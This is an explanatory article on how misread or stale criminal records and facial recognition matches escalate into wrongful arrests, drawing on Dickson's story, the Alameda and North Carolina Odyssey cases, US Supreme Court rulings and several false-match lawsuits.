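# Automated decisions in criminal justice: how misread records escalate, and whether human review and appeal stop them

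## What does it mean for a computer to escalate a misread record?

Police forces, courts and enforcement agencies keep much of what they know about people in databases, and they act on what a search returns. For example, a patrol officer looks up a number plate and finds a report of a stolen car, or a judge reads a list of earlier charges before setting bail. A *record* is a stored entry about a person or an event, such as a warrant, a charge or a debt, that officials or software later treat as fact. Much of the software only stores and retrieves records. An *automated decision system* makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person, such as whether to issue a ticket or whom to name as a suspect.

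Records contain mistakes, and people and programs also misread correct records. Many of these errors presumably cause only a nuisance, such as a wrong bill. The serious harm comes from *escalation*, a series of steps in which each person or program accepts the previous result as correct and adds a heavier consequence. A clerk's error can lead to a warrant, then an arrest, then a week in jail. This can happen without anyone being malicious, or even careless by the ordinary standards of the job.

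### A book club, a punch card and an execution

A complete chain of this sort appears in *Computers Don't Argue* (Dickson, 1965), a short story in the American science fiction magazine *Analog*. It follows a billing dispute from the first complaint to the customer's death, entirely through letters, notices and official messages.

*Computer makes mistake over a late library book* (2018), a question-and-answer page, reprints two passages of a story about Walter A. Child of Panduk, Michigan, including his letter of complaint to the Chicago book club he belongs to. The club bills him by punch card for Rudyard Kipling's *Kim*, priced at $4.98, and he posts his cheque before opening the parcel. Half the pages are missing, so he returns the book and asks for another copy or his money back. The club sends him Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped* instead. He returns that too and gets another automated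 notice. The record of a debt is false from the start, because Child has paid and the club owes him.

Nobody reads Child's reply to the third notice. The club hands the account to a collection agency, whose letters put the sum at $6.83, then $7.51, then $10.01. Child writes to explain, but the agency dismisses his letter as an excuse, accepts the entry showing a debt as evidence, and threatens to sue. This is already *reliance on the previous step*, the fault that recurs in everything that follows.

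A small-claims court in Illinois then gives judgment for $15.66, and a Michigan court issues a duplicate the next day. The case is unjust but minor until the amount owed and the statute number change places on a punch card (*swapped fields*), so that $15.66 now reads as Statute 1566, a criminal matter. Statute 1566 does not exist, and the number on the card becomes 1567, the statute that covers kidnapping.

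That "correction", replacing an impossible code with the nearest valid one, does more damage than the swap. Anyone who sees an impossible code can tell that something went wrong earlier. The replacement removes that warning and leaves an entry that looks normal.

Once the card is read as a record of a kidnapping, everything else on it changes meaning. A book's author becomes a victim, and the surname "Child" becomes a common noun. The second passage on the question-and-answer page is a police message from Panduk to Chicago about a convicted man, "A. Walter", first name not fully known, and his kidnapping of a child named Robert Louis Stevenson. The word "judgment" also fits the misreading, since a civil court gives judgment against a debtor and a criminal court against an offender. All of these words come from the original dispute, and the message omits only the fact that the dispute was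 about a book, which is an example of *lost context*.

Police arrest Child at the club's offices, where he has gone to settle the matter in person. The file has no trial transcript, so the judge sensibly asks for more information, in particular whether the victim was harmed. The reply, that Stevenson is dead at the age of 44, is true but omits that the novelist died in 1894. A personal note to the judge adds that the victim was slain and mentions a possible gang connection.

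The transcript is missing because no kidnapping trial took place, and its absence is probably the best evidence in Child's favour in the file. The judge treats it as a gap in the records. Because of the *missing source documents*, he relies on the computer record alone and sentences Child to death for first-degree murder in connection with the death of a kidnap victim.

The only remedy left is slower than the punishment. Because all records are now on computers, the law in the story allows five days for an appeal and ten for a court to act on it. Child asks the governor for a pardon instead, but the governor is abroad and slow to respond. The warden offers to let Child escape, and Child refuses, confident that the pardon will come. The governor does grant it, but an error in a post-office routing number delays it until after the execution. *Dystopian visions*, an essay on a computing-education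 site, attributes the ending to an out-of-office reply. The routing error caused the final delay, but the governor's absence had already delayed the pardon, and both delays were fatal because of the execution date.

The story is fictional, and Dickson chose every coincidence in it, down to a customer called Child and a book called *Kidnapped*, so it is not evidence of how often real records go wrong or how far the errors spread. Some of its steps are also outdated, since a modern database can reject a dollar amount in a field meant for statutes. But reliance on the previous step, lost context and missing documents never depended on punch cards, and those are the faults to look for in real cases.

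### Why more steps do not mean more safety

Child dies because a literal reading of one field was combined with a confident guess about another. The story is therefore only partly about *literal-minded* machines, meaning machines that apply a code or rule exactly as stored, without checking what it means or whether it makes sense in the case. A strictly literal-minded program would have found no Statute 1566 and rejected the card. Literal-mindedness can protect against an invalid code, though it is dangerous when the stored code is valid but wrong.

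A better question is why so many steps caught nothing. Five offices handling a case ought to be safer than one, and whether they are depends on what each of them looks at. Suppose that anyone who examines the original papers has an even chance of noticing a false entry. If five officials examine the papers independently, the error gets past all of them with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/32,

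or about 3%. If the first official examines the papers and the other four work from the first one's entry, the error gets through half the time, exactly as if the four were not there. (The even chance is only an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic.) Real procedures presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. Still, an entry that has passed through five offices looks well tested whether or not anybody after the first tested it, and so escalation can make a bad record more convincing as it goes along. The duplicate judgment in Michigan has the same effect. It looks like a second court agreeing with the first, and it contains no new evidence at all.

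Escalation also defeats *proportionality*, the principle that a consequence should fit both the seriousness of what a person did and the strength of the evidence that they did it. A single photograph may be good enough for a parking fine, because a mistake does little harm and the driver can dispute it, but it would be a poor reason to put someone in prison. In Child's case, each consequence more or less fits the record as it reads at that moment: a collection letter for an unpaid bill, an arrest warrant for a kidnapping, and, under the law of the story, a death sentence for a murder. But all the charges rest on one entry about a $4.98 book, and an official who compares the penalty only with the charge will never notice that the evidence is no stronger than it was at the start.

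### Review before, appeal after

The two usual remedies are human review and appeal. *Human review* means a check, before the outcome takes effect, by a person who can see the evidence and has the authority and time to change that outcome. A person who only presses "confirm" on a screen does not meet this definition, and neither does one who can only query the same database.

Dickson's story involves many people, but none of them can carry out such a review. Child's lawyer believes him but has no power over the outcome. The judge has that power and asks a good question, but he can see only what the computer holds. The warden is willing to open a door, which would save Child's life but leave the conviction standing. The governor can stop the execution but runs out of time. Asking whether a human was involved in a real system is therefore nearly useless without also asking what that person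 could see, what they could change, and by when.

An *appeal* is a challenge by the affected person, usually after the decision. Review costs the person nothing and can happen without their knowledge. An appeal begins only if they learn of the decision, understand it and object in time, and by then they may already have lost their liberty or their job. It also tends to leave the work of finding the evidence to the person with the least access to it. The five-day limit in the story rests on reasoning that is easy to reconstruct: a computer can find a file in seconds, so why should anyone need months? But finding the file was never the slow part for a defendant. The slow part is working out where a wrong entry came from and getting somebody to produce the paper that disproves it, and faster computers in the courthouse do little to shorten that. (A pardon, which is what Child asks for, is neither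 review nor appeal. It is an act of mercy, and a governor can grant one without finding that the court made a mistake.)

### False, someone else's, or misread

"The computer was wrong" can describe three different situations, which people often confuse. An officer might stop a driver, search for the driver's name and find an arrest warrant.

The record may be **false**, as when a court withdrew the warrant last month but nobody updated the database. The remedy is to correct the entry and every copy other agencies have made. The record of Child's original debt was false in this sense.

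The record may **belong to someone else**. The warrant is valid, but it is for another man with the same name as the driver. The database entry contains no error to correct, and an assurance that it is accurate does not address the driver's complaint. The officer has to compare the driver with the record by date of birth, photograph or fingerprints.

Or the record may be **true but misread**. The warrant is real, and it is for this driver, but it concerns an unpaid fine and the officer takes it for a warrant for a violent crime. Auditing the database would not help, because the entry is correct, and neither would fingerprints, because the officer has the right person. Only knowing what the entry means would help. Criminal charges are especially easy to misread, because a charge means little without its *disposition*, or outcome, such as dismissed, acquitted or convicted. A list of charges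 that omits dispositions can be accurate in every line and still make an innocent person look guilty. True records were misread in the mass terminations of foreign students' legal status in the United States in 2025. Stevenson's death is the story's example of a true record misread, since every word of the reply to the judge was correct.

One of these faults can also turn into another. When somebody misreads a true record and writes the misreading down, they create a new, false record. The Illinois judgment really was for $15.66, but after the misreading, the file contains a kidnapping conviction that never happened. An official who later reads that entry correctly will still be misled, and can discover the error only by going back to the source document. If that document is missing, later steps have no way to correct the error.

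### How much the software does

Systems also differ in how much they leave to people. Number plates are an example, because police and traffic authorities use them in systems with every degree of automation.

At the lowest degree, the software **stores records**. An officer decides to look up a plate, reads the entry and chooses what to do. At the next degree, it **produces hits**. A *hit* is a reported match between a person, face or number plate and a database entry. For example, a roadside camera reads every passing plate, checks it against a list of stolen cars and alerts a patrol to any match. The officer still decides whether to stop the car, but the software has selected which car to look at, so a misread digit can bring suspicion on a driver whom no officer had any reason to suspect. At the highest degree, the software **imposes the consequence**. A speed camera system measures the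 car's speed, reads the plate, finds the owner's address and sends the fine, and a person looks at the case only if the owner objects.

These distinctions are less firm in practice than on paper. If officers stop every car the camera picks out and never ask whether a hit could be wrong, a system that officially only produces hits is in effect imposing stops. This is why the definition of an automated decision system includes the words "or largely determines". Whether a system largely determines a decision depends on how often people depart from its output and whether they have the means to do so, and an organisation's own description of its procedure may not reveal either.

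More automation does not necessarily lead to a heavier consequence. In the story, only the book club's billing system acts by itself, and it just sends notices about a few dollars. A human judge imposes the death sentence after reading entries in a system that only stored them.

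## How does a wrong database entry become an arrest?

An officer who arrests someone on a warrant months after a judge issued it has usually never seen the judge's order. A clerk enters the order in the court's case-management software, which copies it to a database that the police can search. The officer at the roadside reads the entry on a screen or hears it from a dispatcher. If the judge later *recalls* (cancels) the warrant, the cancellation must pass through the same steps. If it gets lost at any of them, the warrant still looks valid to the police.

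An unusually full public account of how wrong database entries lead to arrests comes from Alameda County, California, which includes Oakland. On 1 August 2016 the county's Superior Court replaced a 40-year-old records system with Odyssey, made by the Texas company Tyler Technologies. The following April, Brendon Woods, the county's public defender, and his assistant Charles Denton asked a higher court to make the county court keep accurate records (Woods and Denton, 2017, *Petition for Original Writ of Mandate*). Their office represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, so they were arguing for one side. But the parties had agreed to treat the sworn statements supporting the petition as true, and one of those came from Tracy Wellenkamp, who supervised the court's own criminal clerks.

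### How a cancelled warrant survives

In the old system, Wellenkamp explained, entering one event code was enough to recall a warrant. In Odyssey, the code goes on one tab and the recall date and warrant amount go on another, and the warrant stays active unless the clerk completes both. A clerk working from habit enters only the code and believes the warrant has been recalled. Wellenkamp wrote that this had happened in "a significant number of cases". A union representative quoted by the ABA Journal said one process that took two mouse clicks in the old system could take 25 in the new one.

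Even a correct entry in Odyssey could lead to a mistaken arrest. Police looked people up in CRIMS, a separate database shared by the county's criminal justice agencies, and Odyssey did not reliably send its entries there. On 27 December 2016 a judge ended one man's probation, but the order never reached CRIMS, which still listed him as a probationer barred from a Safeway supermarket in Castro Valley. Police arrested him there twice, once for using the bathroom and once for standing under the awning to get out of the rain, and he spent 14 days in custody.

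In another case, a judge recalled a man's warrant, released him and told him to get booked, which means having the police record his details. He drove to the Berkeley police station as told, but none of the judge's orders was in the system, so the police arrested him on the recalled warrant. He spent two days in jail, and his car was towed.

An officer would not have seen the mistake on screen, because a warrant whose cancellation was lost looks identical to a live one. The man protested that the judge had cancelled it, but someone with a live warrant might say the same. The *minute order*, the clerk's written note of what the judge decided, would settle the matter, but an officer on the street does not have it, and in Alameda the court often could not find it either. More than 12,000 files were waiting to go into Odyssey, and the backlog was growing by 200 to 300 a day. Woods and Denton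 put the chance of finding a future court date in the system at only slightly better than even.

### What the Alameda courts accepted and refused

The public defender's office collected 52 cases in which Odyssey errors had seriously harmed a client or nearly done so. In 21 of them, police had arrested someone on a recalled warrant or for breaking a probation condition that a judge had removed. These arrests averaged three or four a month. Woods told the court that the clients in 26 of the cases had spent a total of 130 days in custody because of the errors. More than 100 people already sentenced to state prison were also stuck in the county jail because staff had not processed their transfer orders.

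From November 2016, the office filed the same motion in every case it handled, about 2,200 in all. The office asked the court to record its orders and pass them to CRIMS within 24 hours, or by the end of the day if they affected whether someone was in custody. The district attorney agreed at the hearing that Odyssey's problems had left some people "wrongfully imprisoned".

The court refused on 3 March 2017. It accepted the facts, including the unlawful arrests, but found that state law requires clerks to enter orders "forthwith" without defining that as within 24 hours. It added that clerical errors affecting people's privacy rights would occur under any case-management system. An appeals court also turned Woods down in late June, according to a news report that the blogger johnchiv (2017) excerpted in *California appeals court rejects public defender's request to fix "flawed" court software*.

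The remark about clerical errors is true, but it answers little because nobody supplied a figure for the old system. Woods and Denton conceded that human error also occurred under the old system, and their 52 cases came from a single office and excluded private lawyers' clients. The evidence therefore establishes that wrongful arrests were happening every month and that the court knew it, but not how much more often they happened than before.

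In a statement quoted in KQED's *Alameda County Court Dispute With Software Vendor Escalates, Could Spark Litigation*, Tyler Technologies blamed the court for switching systems before it was ready and said that "sensational headlines and selected quotes" had produced an inaccurate story. The company's *Setting the Record Straight* (2018) added that Tyler was not responsible for the jail's systems or for the links between its Odyssey software and other agencies, and that the county had insisted on a launch date against Tyler's advice. Chad Finke, the court's executive officer, told KQED that he disagreed with Tyler's version of the facts, but he also thought the question was whether Odyssey suited so large a court, "not so much the software is full of bugs".

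Both explanations could be right. Wellenkamp was describing the screens where clerks enter an order, and Tyler the links that carry it onward. A failure at either point can leave a cancelled warrant still showing as active. Identifying which one failed matters for repairs, because each organisation could blame a part of the system that someone else controlled.

Errors of this kind do not always harm suspects. KTVU's *Police unions say computer glitch is creating backlog of arrest warrants* reports that unions in Santa Clara County, just to the south, complained that more than 2,500 warrants had never been issued after the court there moved to Odyssey. Tyler denied any involvement, and the court denied that Odyssey was malfunctioning. Officers there started asking for hand checks of the paper files during traffic stops, which the unions warned would slow response times. Officers can therefore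 have a record checked against the source document during a stop, and they will ask for this when they have reason to distrust the database, but an officer in Alameda looking at an active warrant had no such reason.

### North Carolina's eCourts

North Carolina signed a $100 million contract with Tyler in 2019 for eCourts, which combined Odyssey with eWarrants, a new online repository of warrants. eCourts went live in four counties on 13 February 2023. By 21 April, the state's court administrators had logged more than 573 software defects, some of them minor.

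Timia Chaplin missed a court date in Wake County in December 2022, and police arrested her for it on 4 March 2023. She came to the rescheduled hearing on 16 March, where the charges against her were dismissed, and Odyssey listed her case as "resolved". On 9 April police arrested her again on the same warrant. In their class-action *Complaint*, Chaplin and Castellanos (2023) allege that Odyssey should have passed the outcome on to eWarrants but failed to. About a week after the second arrest, an officer stopped her for something unrelated. She asked him to check the warrant, and it was still active.

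This repeats the Safeway case in another state, seven years into Odyssey's record of such complaints. Kevin Spruill of Raleigh says officers arrested him three times in 2023 on one warrant that police had already served, and that he needed hours each time to persuade them the system was wrong (Hewlett, 2026, *The Company That Built eCourts Will Pay North Carolinians for Problems*). Persuading them once did not prevent the next arrest, because the people he persuaded had not removed the entry, or could not.

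Paulino Castellanos, the other original plaintiff, was in jail in Lee County on a bond he could not afford. Staff could not find his case in either the paper files or the new system, so for five days his lawyer could not ask a judge to lower the bond. He spent 14 days in jail, but eight of those came after a judge had ordered his release, when officials told him no electronic monitor was available.

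The defendants denied the allegations and largely blamed human error. In spring 2025 the federal judge, William Osteen, let the negligence claim against Tyler go ahead, along with claims against the sheriff of Mecklenburg County. The Assembly, a North Carolina news site, cited his order in reporting that 66 people there had stayed in jail too long within four days of the system's launch. Osteen dismissed the claims against the Wake County sheriff, whose deputies had served warrants that were no longer valid, because state law gives sheriffs immunity for carrying out warrants. The plaintiffs had already dropped their claims against court clerks after the state's Supreme Court extended immunity to clerks. Osteen found only that the plaintiffs had made a plausible claim, and did not decide whether Tyler was at fault.

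No court is now likely to decide that. *Tyler Tech. To Pay $1.5M To Settle NC ECourts Class Action* (Perez, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court on 26 October 2026 to approve a $1.5 million settlement, in which Tyler admits no wrongdoing. The judge had not approved it at the time of the report. Potentially hundreds of people would receive payments, according to Hewlett. If there were 300 (a number chosen only for scale), each would get $5,000 before legal fees. A similar suit against Tyler and county officials in Shelby County, Tennessee, settled for nearly $5 million, according to The Assembly's account of the negotiations in June. The claims against the Mecklenburg sheriff were still open at that point.

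### The national database

A county's mistake can also spread beyond the county. Police across the United States search the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database the FBI has run since 1967. It holds records of stolen property, such as cars, guns and number plates, and of people, including those who are wanted, missing, under a protection order or on a sex offender register. Immigration officials ran foreign students' names through it in 2025.

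The FBI runs NCIC's computers, but local, state and federal agencies enter most of the records, and each agency is responsible for correcting and removing its own. NCIC's rules require agencies to check their entries periodically. Under the same rules, a hit alone is not enough for an arrest. The officer's agency must first ask the agency that entered the record whether the warrant is still outstanding and whether it is for this person. This comes closer to human review than anything in the local systems above, provided that whoever answers the request checks the paper record.

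Federal law does little to ensure that records in the National Crime Information Center (NCIC) are accurate. In 2003 the Justice Department exempted NCIC from the Privacy Act's requirement that agencies keep accurate and complete records about people, arguing that investigators cannot always know in advance which information is accurate. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many NCIC warrants are out of date on a given day.

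More is known about missing dispositions. Criminal histories sit in a separate FBI index, which police reach through the same network. An arrest normally enters the index when police send in fingerprints. The outcome, or disposition, comes months later from a different office, and someone has to match it to the arrest. If it never arrives, the arrest stays in the index without an outcome. In 2006, the US Attorney General reported that about half of the records in the index had no final disposition. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2015 that 20 states had dispositions for more than three-quarters of their arrest records in 2012, up from 16 in 2006. Both figures are old, and the records may be more complete now.

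The gap can arise because a court never recorded an outcome and so cannot report it. In Alameda, Woods and Denton found that Odyssey files sometimes left out dismissals altogether.

### Codes and names read literally

In all of these cases, the software kept accurate information too long or failed to pass it on. Sometimes the software or the person using it misreads an entry from the start. In Alameda, a coding error in Odyssey changed every requirement to register with the police for a drug offence into a requirement to register as a sex offender. The error was not fixed until the end of October 2016. When a judge moved to a different courtroom, Odyssey also put that judge's name on every case heard there, including hearings from before the move.

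Joseph Tartaro, a security researcher in California, chose the number plate "NULL" as a joke, since programmers use "null" to mark a field with nothing in it. A company that processed parking tickets apparently matched tickets with no plate number to his car, when it should have treated the owners as unknown. Tartaro told the DEF CON hacking conference in 2019 that he had received demands for more than $12,000 for other people's violations.

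People can be just as literal. In 2007 an Irish police officer found that colleagues had been recording Polish drivers under the name "Prawo Jazdy", which is Polish for "driving licence". They had copied the heading at the top of the card into the field for the driver's name. The police database had more than 50 entries under that name, with traffic offences all over the country and a different address each time. The published accounts don't mention anyone going to jail, but an officer who didn't know about the mistake and searched for the name would have found a long official record for a man who did not exist.

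### Why the evidence still counts

In US criminal cases, the main penalty for an unlawful search is the *exclusionary rule*, which bars prosecutors from using what the police found. If the rule applied to arrests on warrants that were no longer valid, prosecutors could lose convictions when courts or police kept bad records. The Supreme Court has twice declined to apply it to such arrests.

In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), Phoenix police stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The computer in the patrol car listed a warrant for a minor offence, so they arrested him and found marijuana in his car. A judge had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but apparently no court clerk had told the sheriff's office. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that the rule excluding illegally obtained evidence exists to deter misconduct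 by police, not errors by court clerks. It held that clerks have no stake in whether a prosecution succeeds, so excluding the evidence would not make them more careful, and that the officer had done what any reasonable officer would do.

*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this to a mistake by the police's own staff. An investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked a clerk to check for warrants against Bennie Herring. She called neighbouring Dale County, where the sheriff's computer listed one, and the investigator asked for a faxed copy. The Dale County clerk could not find the paper warrant and learned that it had been recalled five months before. She rang back within 10 to 15 minutes, but the investigator had already arrested Herring and found methamphetamine in his pocket and, in his truck, a gun he could not legally own because of an earlier felony conviction.

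The check against the source document quickly found the error, but the officers had already made the arrest. The Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, ruling that one clerk's isolated mistake did not justify excluding the evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that exclusion lets guilty people go free, and so is justified only for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances for "recurring or systemic negligence".

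Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority got the incentives wrong. Employers take more care when they have to pay for their staff's negligence, and a sheriff who risks losing convictions over stale warrants has a reason to audit the database. She also doubted that wrongly arrested people had any other remedy. The arresting officer usually has immunity, the department is not automatically liable for an employee's negligence, and it may be impossible to find out which employee made the error.

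The majority's answer is strongest when errors are rare, as the clerks in both cases testified they were. It is less convincing for Alameda, where one office's clients faced three or four wrongful arrests a month. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately in *Evans* that police could not reasonably rely on a records system that routinely leads to false arrests and has no way to ensure its accuracy. Alameda's is beginning to look like such a system. A defendant would still have to prove the pattern, though, and Woods needed 100 lawyers and help from the court's own staff to document it.

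Events in North Carolina mostly matched Ginsburg's prediction about other remedies, except that the software company agreed to pay. The exclusionary rule would not have helped Chaplin or Spruill directly, because it protects only people on whom the police find something. It would have helped them indirectly, by giving somebody a reason to delete the warrant before an officer searched for their names.

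## How does a facial recognition match become an arrest?

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a large collection of pictures of known people and returns the faces that look most similar to it. When an officer copies the name attached to one of those faces into a case file, the officer creates a new record that nobody can correct by going back to the courthouse. A cancelled warrant, by contrast, was once valid, and there should be a court order somewhere that proves the cancellation.

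Police in the United States need *probable cause* to arrest someone, meaning a factual basis for believing that person committed a crime. Police policies usually treat a face match only as an *investigative lead*, which may direct an inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest. Under the model policy of the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, for example, a search result is not a positive identification and does not establish probable cause. A wrongful arrest becomes likely when officers treat the lead as an identification without finding new evidence.

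### From a photograph to a name

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is suing two Florida police agencies on behalf of Robert Dillon, who was arrested after a false match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) clearly describes how a search works.

An operator starts with a *probe image*, often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face in it and converts the features into a set of numbers called a *template*. It then compares that template with the stored template of every photograph in the database, gives each pair a *similarity score*, and returns a *candidate list* of the closest faces, which can run to dozens or hundreds. An officer or analyst looks through the list and may pick someone. If they do, the next steps, which don't involve the software, might be a phone call, a photo lineup and an application to a judge for an arrest warrant.

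The two photographs in a comparison are rarely equal in quality. Database pictures are usually mugshots or driving-licence photos, taken from the front in good light. The probe image may be dark, blurred or taken from above, and each defect makes the score less reliable. The databases are also very large. One in Florida, run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and at least 196 agencies could search it.

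Once an officer has chosen a name, the case file tends to leave out the other candidates. In a Cleveland murder case, a search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives obtained a warrant to search his home and found a gun. They had not told the judge who issued it that they had used facial recognition or that the software had also returned other people, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. The trial judge excluded the evidence in January 2025 and compared the match to an anonymous tip. An appeals court reversed that decision in September and sent the case back, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

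Tolbert's case also had a weakness that better software could not have fixed. The killer's face was not visible in the footage of the shooting, so officers searched with footage taken six days later, somewhere else, of a man whose build, hair, clothes and walk seemed similar. Even a perfect match would have identified only the man in the later footage.

### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance of guilt

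The sergeant who ran the search in Dillon's case reported "a 93% match on facial features". That figure is a similarity score, which only measures how close two templates are, on a scale that the software's designers chose. Other systems score from zero to 1,000. Most people would presumably take the figure to mean that Dillon was 93% likely to be the man in the picture, but the score doesn't take into account other evidence, such as where he lived. It would have been the same if he had lived on another continent, although he would then have been much less likely to be the culprit than if he had lived across the road from the crime.

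That chance depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of true cases among everyone checked, before the system gives its answer. Suppose a database holds the faces of 10 million people, and the software wrongly matches a stranger to the probe image one time in a million. A wrong match of this kind is a *false positive*. The expected number in one search is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 innocent candidates.

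Suppose also that the culprit has an even chance of being in the database, and that the software finds him 90% of the time if he is. He will then appear on the list in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of searches. When he does, he is one of about 11 candidates, so a candidate picked at random is the culprit with a probability of about

0.45 × 1/11 ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

Even with an error rate of one in a million, searching a database of 10 million people would produce about 10 false matches, and at most one person in the database is the culprit.

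Officers will usually look hardest at the top of the candidate list, and a good algorithm will usually rank the culprit first if he is on it. If it always did, the top candidate would be the culprit in 45% of searches, compared with 4% for a candidate picked at random. No ranking can do better, because in the other 55% of searches the culprit is not on the list. A higher minimum score would remove some innocent candidates, but it would also miss more culprits. A system set to show the closest faces regardless of score will fill the list even when the culprit isn't in the database.

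These numbers are all assumptions, and a real search could do much better or much worse. But a lead that is right 45% of the time is well worth an afternoon of a detective's time. The difficulty lies in how the detective follows it up.

### Robert Dillon and the lineup

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and rang her mother. The rest of this account comes from Dillon's complaint, which gives one side but quotes the police file in places.

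An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen, and Dillon's lawyers believe those photographs became the probe image. The restaurant's manager told the investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer. On 15 December, James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, emailed O'Connell the 93% match. O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He remembers O'Connell answering, "I'm convinced it's you."

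In January the police showed six photographs to the manager, but nobody showed them to the girl. The manager was "100% percent sure" that the man was number two, Dillon. She had been busy on the night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl.

The manager's choice partly repeats the software's match, so it is not fully independent evidence. The software had picked Dillon out of a huge collection because he resembled the man on the footage, and the police chose the other five photographs because they resembled Dillon. A witness who remembers the culprit correctly will therefore tend to choose Dillon, even if he is not the culprit.

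A lineup identification is weaker evidence when software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit. In a hypothetical case, the suspect has a 45% chance of being guilty, as in the earlier example, and a witness would pick the real culprit from a lineup 80% of the time. If she would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 10% of the time, her choice raises the probability of guilt to about 87%. If she would pick an innocent lookalike found by software 60% of the time, her choice raises it to only about 52%. She may be equally confident in both cases, and a judge reading the file cannot tell them apart.

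O'Connell also had better evidence, which suggested that Dillon was the wrong man. He requested a search of number-plate cameras, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side. That was not conclusive, since Dillon could have travelled in another car. But a man who lived 300 miles away was unlikely to be a regular customer, and O'Connell could easily have checked the scar.

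The file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July 2024 O'Connell applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application included the 93% figure and the manager's choice. It left out the camera search, Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the manager's remark about a regular customer. It also described Dillon as "the same subject" whom Walters had identified by facial recognition, as if the lineup identification were independent of the software match.

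A deputy in Dillon's own county arrested him on 26 August 2024. When Dillon and his wife protested that he had never been there, the deputy replied, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail and put up the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. Asked about the case, the Jacksonville Beach police said that the decision on a warrant belonged solely to the prosecutor's office. The Jacksonville sheriff said that if anyone brought him a face match as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office.

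Each of them pointed to a check that someone else should have made, and the police policy did little to prevent this. Under the policy, face matches were "strictly investigative leads" and officers were to rely on the agency's "own identity determination". It did not explain what this required, so an officer could easily believe that a lineup was enough.

The same sheriff's office was involved in a second case. Jalil Richardson of North Carolina spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft that investigators later decided he had not committed, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home and job*. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

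### Angela Lipps and Jason Killinger

Armed officers arrested Angela Lipps of Elizabethton, Tennessee, in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, roughly 1,200 miles away. According to her lawsuit over the facial recognition match, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she had never been to North Dakota and spent the next six months in jail. She says she went without her medication and dentures there, and had lost her home, car and belongings by the time she was released.

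The search used Clearview AI, a commercial service whose database consists largely of photographs collected from the internet. West Fargo police held the licence and have told reporters that the neighbouring Fargo force made "numerous requests" to use it. Lipps, who is seeking $10 million, alleges that a Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, sought the warrant on the match alone, although no bank witness had identified her and no transaction connected her to North Dakota. If her account is right, a phone call to Tennessee to check where she was on the dates of the thefts might have been enough to rule her out.

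In September 2023, cameras at a casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger, a long-haul lorry driver, as a trespasser, reportedly a "100 percent match". According to Wilkins in *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest*, a police officer, Richard Jager, arrested him, and he was in custody for about 12 hours. The police could have checked his identity on the spot, since he was there in person and reportedly had valid identification with him. Killinger is now suing the city, and IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest* adds that the case has grown since he first filed it.

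The record belonged to someone else, but a man's documents can reveal that only if the officer is willing to believe them over the screen. A score of 100% makes that harder, because it seems to leave no room for a lookalike. (The tendency to accept a machine's answer and to search less for evidence against it is called *automation bias*, and researchers have tested it in experiments.)

### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the limits of a warrant

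On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier thought his Texas driving licence was fake and turned him away. The Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial describes what happened next, based on the judge's opinion in the resulting lawsuit.

A Florence detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still from the bank's camera through facial recognition software. It returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a picture from a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was also Osorio's, but the court file doesn't explain why. Judging by the images in the file, Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but their head shapes, features, complexions and haircuts were different.

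Kilmer swore in a criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot using investigative tools, compared it with the video, and concluded that both showed the same man. He did not mention facial recognition. Police in Florida arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he got bail on 24 January. In March a grand jury indicted him on both counts. Prosecutors dropped the case for good on 7 May, after Osorio proved that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man was at the bank.

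(Some press reports give earlier dates for these arrests. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts Osorio's in 2024, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* puts Dillon's in 2023. Those are the years of the alleged crimes.)

A judge considering a warrant normally sees only what the officer has sworn, and a grand jury hears the prosecution's evidence without a defence lawyer to challenge it. This limits how well warrants and indictments protect people from mistaken arrest and prosecution. In this case, neither the judge nor the grand jury could compare the photographs unless somebody supplied them, or ask about a software search that nobody had mentioned. The indictment, issued two months after the arrest, was a second official approval of the same comparison of two faces.

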